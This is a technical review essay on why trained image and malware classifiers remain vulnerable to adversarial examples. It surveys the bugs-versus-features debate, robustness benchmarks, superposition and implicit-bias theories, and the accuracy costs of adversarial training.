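# Why Trained Classifiers Keep Exploitable Weaknesses, and What Repairing Them Costs

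## What a classifier learns and how its weaknesses are measured

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Classifiers are used to filter spam, identify objects in photographs and detect malware. Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly, and many classifiers now score very well. But a classifier with high clean accuracy can still misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. It can also fail on ordinary inputs that come from a different camera, hospital or year than its training data. Researchers have studied such failures since at least 2004 and have found ways to reduce them, but most of these remedies somewhat lower clean accuracy.

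### Fitting a classifier to examples

Training starts from labelled examples, pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct category. A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. For any input $x$ the network computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities $p_w(c \mid x)$, and its answer is the category with the highest one. The loss is a number that says how badly the current weights fit the examples. A common choice is

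$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An example whose correct category gets probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum. If the correct category gets only 0.01, the example adds about 4.6. The gradient $\nabla_w L(w)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w),$$

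where $\eta$ is a small step size, and repeats this many thousands of times, in practice on a small random batch of examples at each step. As Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe it, the quantity that training minimises is typically this loss plus a regularisation term, for instance a penalty on large weights, and the total serves as an estimate of the error on new data. Standard training means fitting a classifier like this with no measure against attack.

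A trained classifier gives an answer for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one category to another. When there are only two categories, the classifier often computes a single score and compares it with a decision threshold, so the boundary is wherever the score equals the threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues observe in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017) that a finite training set does little to constrain the score in regions with few examples.

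Moving the threshold trades false alarms, which are harmless inputs that a detector flags, against missed cases, which are harmful inputs that it lets through. The share of attacks a detector catches therefore means little without its false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of a "naive Bayes" spam filter, which adds up evidence from individual words, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. When a false alarm was counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam message, the filter flagged a message only if the odds of its being spam exceeded 5.5 to 1. It missed 94 spam messages and raised 2 false alarms. When a false alarm was counted as 1,000 times as bad, the required odds rose to about 500 to 1, the misses rose to 165 and the false alarms fell to 1.

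### What a test set leaves out

Developers usually check a classifier on a test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data that were held back from training. Accuracy on the test set is a sound estimate of average accuracy on that source, but it is a poor guide to rare errors. If 10,000 test images contain no case of some failure, the failure could still affect about 3 in 10,000 images from the same source (the usual 95% bound). A failure on inputs that the source practically never produces will not show up in a test set of any feasible size. There are many such inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so there are roughly $10^{7398}$ possible images, and almost none of them are images a camera would ever take.

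A held-back test set also shares the peculiarities of the training set. Suppose one hospital stamps its X-rays and also treats sicker patients. The stamp then predicts illness in both sets, so test accuracy can't show whether the classifier relies on the lungs or the stamp. This becomes apparent only under distribution shift, when the data a classifier is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

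A weakness does no harm until the classifier receives inputs that trigger it. An attacker may search for such inputs, or conditions may change with no attacker involved, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Developers may also train another model against the classifier, using it as a learned grader, a trained model whose scores decide which outputs of a second model count as good. Training then pushes the second model towards whatever scores well, including outputs the grader scores highly by mistake, even though no one intends an attack. With an attacker or a learned grader, unlike with a new scanner, the inputs change in response to the classifier itself. Dalvi and colleagues made this point about spammers. They noted that methods for handling ordinary drift in data do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier, so those methods alone cannot solve the problem.

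### Where the subject came from

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, up to 20 per message. Adding the words most typical of legitimate mail got all 481 spam messages past the filter at each of the three false-alarm penalties the researchers tested. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter still missed between 408 and 414. The researchers then built a second filter that checks whether the spammer could have produced each message by disguising spam. Against added words, it missed 93 at the lowest penalty, about as many as the first filter missed on unaltered mail. That result depends on the spammer behaving exactly as the researchers assumed when they built the filter. When they let both sides keep adapting to each other, the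 filter's performance in the word-adding game kept alternating between two levels.

Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on classifiers to a paper by Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by related work from Lowd and Meek. Many later papers date the subject from 2014, when it reached deep neural networks, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. The early attacks worked on linear classifiers, in which each word or feature contributes a fixed amount to the score, and for some years it was a popular idea that nonlinear classifiers might resist attack. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could conceive got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli attribute this result to the attack, which was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one, so its failure did not show that the detector would resist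 a stronger attack.

Biggio and colleagues developed the stronger attack, which again uses the gradient but takes it with respect to the input. They computed how the score responds to each feature and changed the features step by step to lower the score. They tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted about 100 keywords per file. Removing content can break a PDF, so they only added keywords. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file after they added 5 to 10 keywords per file. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector.

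Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests. The researchers traced this to flat regions where the score barely changes, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to follow. Once they added a term that pulled the features towards those of legitimate files, the attack made progress against the networks too. They also made a linear classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7, although the altered image looked only slightly like a 7.

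At about the same time, a second group found the same weakness outside security research. To understand what deep networks had learned, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see substantial changes to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible, and the group named the altered images "adversarial examples".

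On handwritten digits, changes chosen to cause errors reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, though they averaged only roughly 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The effect of a change therefore depends mostly on its direction, and a random direction is very unlikely to be harmful. Other networks, including some trained on different examples, often misclassified the same altered images, so it is hard to blame an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs are too rare to turn up in a test set but lie close to almost every test case.

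*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took these findings as a sign that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that make a label correct. It also stressed that simple linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks. The experiments support a narrower claim, that a classifier can be accurate on data from a given source and still be unstable around nearly every item from it.

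### Measuring robustness

Most of the research since then has used images, and three public collections recur throughout. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories such as cat, truck and airplane, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 categories. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and an ImageNet image at a common resolution has 150,528 (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

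An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. To measure how often this can happen, researchers have to fix how large a change they allow. Write $f_c(x)$ for the classifier's score for category $c$, $y$ for the correct category and $\delta$ for the change to the input. The altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example within the limit if

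$$\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker is allowed, and $p$ indicates how to measure the change. Two distances dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

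The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value move by up to 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since it cannot drop below zero. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once and choose the most helpful direction for each.

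The usual $\ell_2$ budget on the same images is 0.5, which permits different changes. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by half the full range, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. An attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about 2.3 steps. Moving every value by 8 steps would give an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the limit. Robustness figures under the two distances are therefore not comparable, and neither are figures for different budgets.

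Robust accuracy applies the definition to a whole test set. In its exact form it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon \right\}.$$

Since $\delta = 0$ is among the permitted changes, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Computing it exactly is out of reach for networks of practical size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), point out that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers run attacks instead and count the test inputs that are still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried. The resulting figure is an upper estimate. An attack that finds an adversarial example proves a failure, but an attack that finds none may simply have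 been too weak, as happened with the PDF detector of 2013. (Mathematical certification gives a lower estimate, which often falls far below the truth.)

The budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 and 0.5 for both CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet, which earlier researchers chose so that no change within the limit would alter the correct label. They describe robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since real attackers can also rotate an image or shift its colours. Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how quickly a classifier deteriorates. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the one of two classifiers with better clean accuracy may well collapse sooner. For changes without an attacker, such as natural blur and noise in photographs, Croce and colleagues average accuracy over types and severities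 of corruption instead of searching for the worst case.

The RobustBench website, which accompanies the paper of the same name, tests published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation has found. In a copy from April 2026, a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used image network, with standard training ranks last of the 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper estimate, is 0.0%.

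## Why predictive but fragile patterns are learned

Standard training lowers the loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, even one that people can't see and that a small change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image collections contain many such patterns and that adversarial examples work largely because classifiers rely on them. If so, the classifier has learned something true about the data, so the usual remedies for error, such as preventing it from memorising chance patterns in its training set, would not remove the weakness.

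### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two categories, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho,$$

which means that the feature and the label tend to have the same sign. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change for every input:

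$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Suppose every photograph of a cat contains the same faint pattern, which moves each of the image's 3,072 values one step up or down on a scale from 0 to 255, and every photograph of a dog contains the reverse pattern. Everything else in the image acts as independent noise of about 10 steps per value, so nobody could see the pattern. But if a classifier lines up all 3,072 values with the pattern and averages them, the noise shrinks to about 0.18 steps while the signal stays at 1. The average separates cats from dogs almost perfectly, and its usefulness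 is about 0.98. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can move the average for a cat from +1 to −7. The feature's usefulness under this attack is about −6.9, and nearly every prediction flips.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse an exactly solvable case in which each category is a normally distributed cloud of points, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The fitted classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the directions are uncorrelated, each one's weight is the centre's offset divided by the variance. A direction in which the data hardly vary can therefore get a large weight even when the offset is small, and a small push in that direction then changes the score a lot. For a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. Vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch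 between the distances that matter in the data and the $\ell_2$ distance chosen to measure attacks.

### Images rebuilt from robust features

If the weakness comes from patterns in the data, standard training on images without those patterns should produce a more robust classifier. Ilyas and colleagues could not edit the patterns directly, so they used a second network as a guide. This was a ResNet-50, a common image network, that they had trained adversarially, meaning on inputs attacked anew at every step with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

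For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted it over 1,000 gradient steps until the guide's last layer before the category scores produced nearly the same values for both images. They then gave the adjusted image the label of $x$. Since the guide relies mostly on robust features, the adjusted image should carry the robust features of $x$. Its other features come from the randomly chosen image and are unrelated to the label. They trained a classifier on these rebuilt images with standard training and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they also rebuilt the images with a standard classifier as the guide.

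| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained guide | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt with the standard guide | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

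Standard training on the changed images produced some robustness, so the data must play a part. But most of the guide's robustness did not carry over, and the gap between the two networks grows with the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The classifier trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

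### Training on wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether a classifier can learn the task from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so that this classifier would assign it to a chosen category, and relabelled the image as that category. In one version they chose the category at random. In the other they always used the next category on the list, so birds were labelled as cats and cats as deer. The altered images look just like the originals, so nearly all the labels in the first version, and all of them in the second, look wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

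On CIFAR-10, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy with random categories and 43.7% with the next category on the list. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine kinds of animal, the new classifier reached 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6% for ordinary training. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments.

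The next-category result is the more surprising of the two. In that training set, every image labelled "cat" looks like a bird, and every image that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A classifier that had learned the visible patterns would label real cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong, but this one got 43.7% right. Those bird pictures were connected with the label "cat" only by the small changes that had made the first classifier classify them as cats. Some of these changes must therefore resemble something in real cat photographs that a classifier can use to recognise cats.

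The same idea would explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Networks that learn from similar data would pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-category images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

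### The dispute over bugs and features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling experiment and that no attempt at replication failed. The disagreement was about what the results mean.

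One worry was that the altered images contained faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes its connection with the label, but an attack towards "cat" then raises it by 0.1 in every image newly labelled "cat", and a classifier can learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with a linear classifier restricted to features he had proved to be robust. After training on the random-label images, it scored 23.5% on real ones, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from these traces. After training on the next-category images, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Relying on robust features in that dataset leads to wrong answers, as intended, and Goh found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the 43.7%.

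In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) objected that the experiment doesn't need adversarial changes. He trained a network for only two epochs (passes through the training images), collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its predictions. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the real test set. He also labelled pictures of clothing with the predictions of a network trained to read digits, and a new network trained on those pictures classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. In his view, the labels transfer what the first network learned, a process known as distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this restated their own hypothesis, since the first network could pass on useful features only if its predictions depended on them.

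Wallace's result does mean that success after training on wrong labels isn't enough to show that invisible features exist. The better evidence comes from a comparison in Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which varied the kind of change and kept the relabelling scheme the same. Nakkiran trained ten further networks of the same design as the one under attack. He then looked for changes that would make the attacked network $f$ choose the target category while the other ten, $f_i$, kept the correct one, by minimising

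$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big].$$

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, these changes fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but made a freshly trained network choose the target category only 0.8% of the time. Changes from the standard attack made a freshly trained network choose the target category 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran ran the next-category experiment with his own changes, the new classifier got 2.5% of real images right, compared with 23.7% for standard changes. His changes caused the same error in the attacked network but contained almost nothing that another network could learn from. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs because they exploit quirks of one trained network rather than a property of the data.

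Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels had bent its decision boundary close to the data. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was still robust.

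Engstrom and colleagues accepted both findings. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs alone would therefore not solve the problem. They also said that classifiers trained on the next-category images followed the non-robust features more than the visible ones, but this seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's standard $\ell_\infty$ version, the new classifier chose the category that the visible pattern suggested for 40.4% of real images and the correct one for 23.7%. With an $\ell_2$ attack, the figures were 27.3% and 33.2%.

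The evidence for non-robust features rests more on the experiments than on the formal definition, which is weaker. Nakkiran argues that the definition is empty, because for every robust feature one can write down a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. Engstrom and colleagues concede a related problem, that the definition would also count a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as non-robust. They answer that such mixtures could not have produced the next-category result, because an attack would flip only the useless part.

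In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features in methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. These features were of little use, while robust and natural features remained useful. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to training with labels. This would narrow the original claim, because a feature can help predict labels without describing images well, but developers train most classifiers with labels.

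### How many are bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each weakness occurs. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. They averaged the copies' output probabilities for an image before and after the attack, measured the change with a standard distance, and divided it by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two categories involved. A score near 1 means that the copies also assign the altered image to another category, so the attack has probably changed a feature of the data. A score near 0 means that the attack barely changes the copies' outputs, so the example is classed as a bug.

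They tested Nakkiran's method by applying small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to adversarial examples made with a budget of 16/255. Examples from a standard attack stayed in the target category 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method returned to their original category 85.7% of the time, so these examples depend on a precise arrangement of pixel values.

The following figures show the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss.

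| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

With standard training, bugs dominate at the smallest budget and almost disappear at 8/255. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature, but once the budget is large enough to reverse features, gradient attacks mostly do that. The cut-off is a choice, and tightening it from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between bugs and features.

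Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The size of perturbation needed to alter a feature of the data also stayed at about 0.013 per value, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This is probably the best evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, because sharpness-aware minimisation reduced one and left the other unchanged. The exact share of each is less certain, because the method for separating them treats whatever the copies have in common as a property of the data, and networks of one design could also share a flaw that comes from the implicit bias of their training.

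### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Crawford and colleagues also attacked the classifier trained on rebuilt images. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful examples scored below 0.10, so the attack mostly reversed features, even though the rebuilding was supposed to have removed the non-robust ones. They infer that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so a network given only robust features will still learn non-robust ones.

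Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed this earlier in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* and called it entanglement. They argue that a non-robust feature might respond either to an artefact of the data that has nothing to do with the visible object, or to a small part of a visible pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" by itself but is easy to alter.

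To test the second possibility, they trained a classifier on relabelled adversarial examples, where only non-robust features should be useful, and tested it on rebuilt images, where only robust features should be. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier should do no better than guessing. With random relabelling, it scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with guides of various strengths, where guessing gives 10%. To rule out the traces Goh found as the explanation, they repeated the test with labels permuted in a fixed way, so that robust features would mislead the classifier. It then scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On the nine animal groups from ImageNet, the classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4% in this second test, where guessing gives 11.1%.

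Springer and colleagues point out that without entanglement the second version should have scored below chance, so even a small margin above chance is evidence of entanglement. But the CIFAR-10 margin is very small. If rebuilt images still contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues report, a classifier that has learned only those features could score above chance without entanglement.

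There is stronger evidence for another prediction, that if robust features are more widely shared between networks, attacks made against a slightly robust network should transfer better than attacks made against a standard one. Springer and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a particular wrong category did transfer much better. They transferred best when made against a network trained to resist very small changes, with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1/16.

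### More features than dimensions

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores features. Each layer represents an input as a list of $n$ numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that $n$-dimensional space. At most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than $n$ of them in directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. When feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$, it also produces a false signal of $a_i \langle \vec f_i, \vec f_j \rangle$ for feature $j$. The network can learn to filter out these false signals when they are small, as they are on ordinary inputs.

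Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop an earlier suggestion that attackers exploit the overlap between features. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature to the target, or 0.5 in total. The change would look like noise to a person, because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

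Gorton and Lewis first tested this on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. They trained 30 such models, varying how often features appeared in the data, because rarer features lead to more superposition. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these models superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

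The evidence that superposition makes real networks vulnerable is indirect. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, that others had trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. They fitted each one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's numbers from a small set of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer they examined, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features were active for an ordinary image and 351 for an adversarial one. They couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the weakness it causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes from toy models and vision transformers, a newer type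 of image network, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes may matter more elsewhere.

The relabelling experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Gorton and Lewis explain its result by saying that adversarial changes activate combinations of features that the network actually uses, so another network can learn from them. A better test would change the network while keeping the data the same. If fragile patterns in the data are the whole cause, reducing superposition should not help much. If superposition is the main cause, reducing it should make the network clearly more robust, and a network short of space should be vulnerable even when its data contain no fragile predictors. The toy models already fit that last prediction, because their data have no labels to predict. Making a real network larger would not be a conclusive test, since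 it might use the extra room to store more features. To test for entanglement, one could remove a suspected fragile pattern from the images and see whether the classifier also gets worse at recognising the visible object. Removing an independent artefact should not have that effect.

### Simple patterns and textures

Springer and colleagues suggest two reasons why a classifier may not favor robust features over fragile ones when both are available. First, networks learn simple functions more easily than complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Second, once some features have reduced the loss, the gradient becomes small and the network learns further features only slowly. If it learns the fragile features first, it may never learn the robust ones.

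*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) showed how strongly neural networks can prefer simple patterns. The researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs so that either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied on the digits, which are simpler, and their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the digits between images.

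Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found a similar bias toward texture over shape. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by the skin. The group also made a version of ImageNet without the usual texture information, which Ilyas and colleagues note improved resistance to certain kinds of image corruption. The bias is not fixed, and Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on far more images, classified most such images by shape. People can also see texture, and replacing it takes a large change to the image, so a network that relies on shape may still be vulnerable to the small changes that make adversarial examples.

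## Why training and high dimension leave errors near every input

Fragile patterns in the data cannot be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran trained a network on black and white images that contained none, and it was still easy to fool. The large number of input values may contribute, since an attacker can change thousands of them slightly and the effects add up. Gradient descent may also contribute, because it can produce a fragile classifier even when a more robust one fits the same data. Some theorists have argued that in high dimension any classifier that makes errors must have errors close to nearly every input, however it is trained.

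### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave the simplest argument from the number of inputs. Take a linear classifier with the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, whose answer depends on the sign of the score. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which yields

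$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each has a weight of size 0.1 and can change by up to 8/255, the worst-case change moves the score by $3072 \times 0.1 \times 8/255 \approx 9.6$. If the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{3072} \times 0.1 \times 8/255 \approx 0.17$. The worst case is about 55 times as large, which is the square root of the number of values. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that strong random noise did less harm than a tiny, deliberately chosen change.

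Deep networks often behave almost linearly over short distances. Many consist of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLUs, and a network of such units is exactly linear within each of a large number of regions. The 2014 paper suggested that designers favour such components because they make training easier, but that they also make networks vulnerable.

However, a shift of 9.6 can change the predicted category only if the original score is smaller than that in magnitude. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from an input to the decision boundary of a linear classifier is $|s(x)| / \|w\|_1$, and both $|s(x)|$ and $\|w\|_1$ can grow with the number of values. Suppose the two categories differed by 0.25 in every value, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores could then be 38 and −38, and the attack would flip neither. High dimension therefore helps the attacker only when the classifier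 relies on differences between the categories that are small in each value.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) similarly argued that linearity isn't a sufficient explanation, and that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks, so the curvature of real networks must matter as well. The linear argument explains how a small change can have a large effect, but not why training would produce a boundary so close to the data.

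### Which solution gradient descent picks

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many different ways. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to settle on one kind of solution among them. Theorists understand this tendency best in two-layer networks, which compute

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

and answer with the sign of $N(x)$. Each term is a neuron, which is active when $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ is positive. Proofs usually concern gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved that once gradient flow has made the loss small enough to classify every training example correctly, the weights $\theta$ keep growing but settle into a fixed direction. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for

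$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i N(x_i) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Training roughly minimizes the size of the weights while still giving every example a score of at least 1, though it may stop short of the true minimum. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. But *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that the same bias toward small weights can make neural networks non-robust.

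They considered training examples of length $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions that are nearly at right angles to one another, with a fixed share in each category. Some two-layer network classifies them all correctly and withstands changes of a size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible order. But every network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to a much smaller change, of a size proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ examples. Adding this same change to the examples in one category and subtracting it from those in the other flips the network's classification of every training example.

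This result covers only the training examples, whereas robustness usually matters on new inputs. It also requires fewer examples than dimensions, but CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also proved a version for larger training sets, which requires only that few enough examples score exactly at the margin, but it's hard to know in advance when that condition holds. In their experiments, the same kind of change still flipped the classification of almost all examples when the training set was much larger than the number of dimensions.

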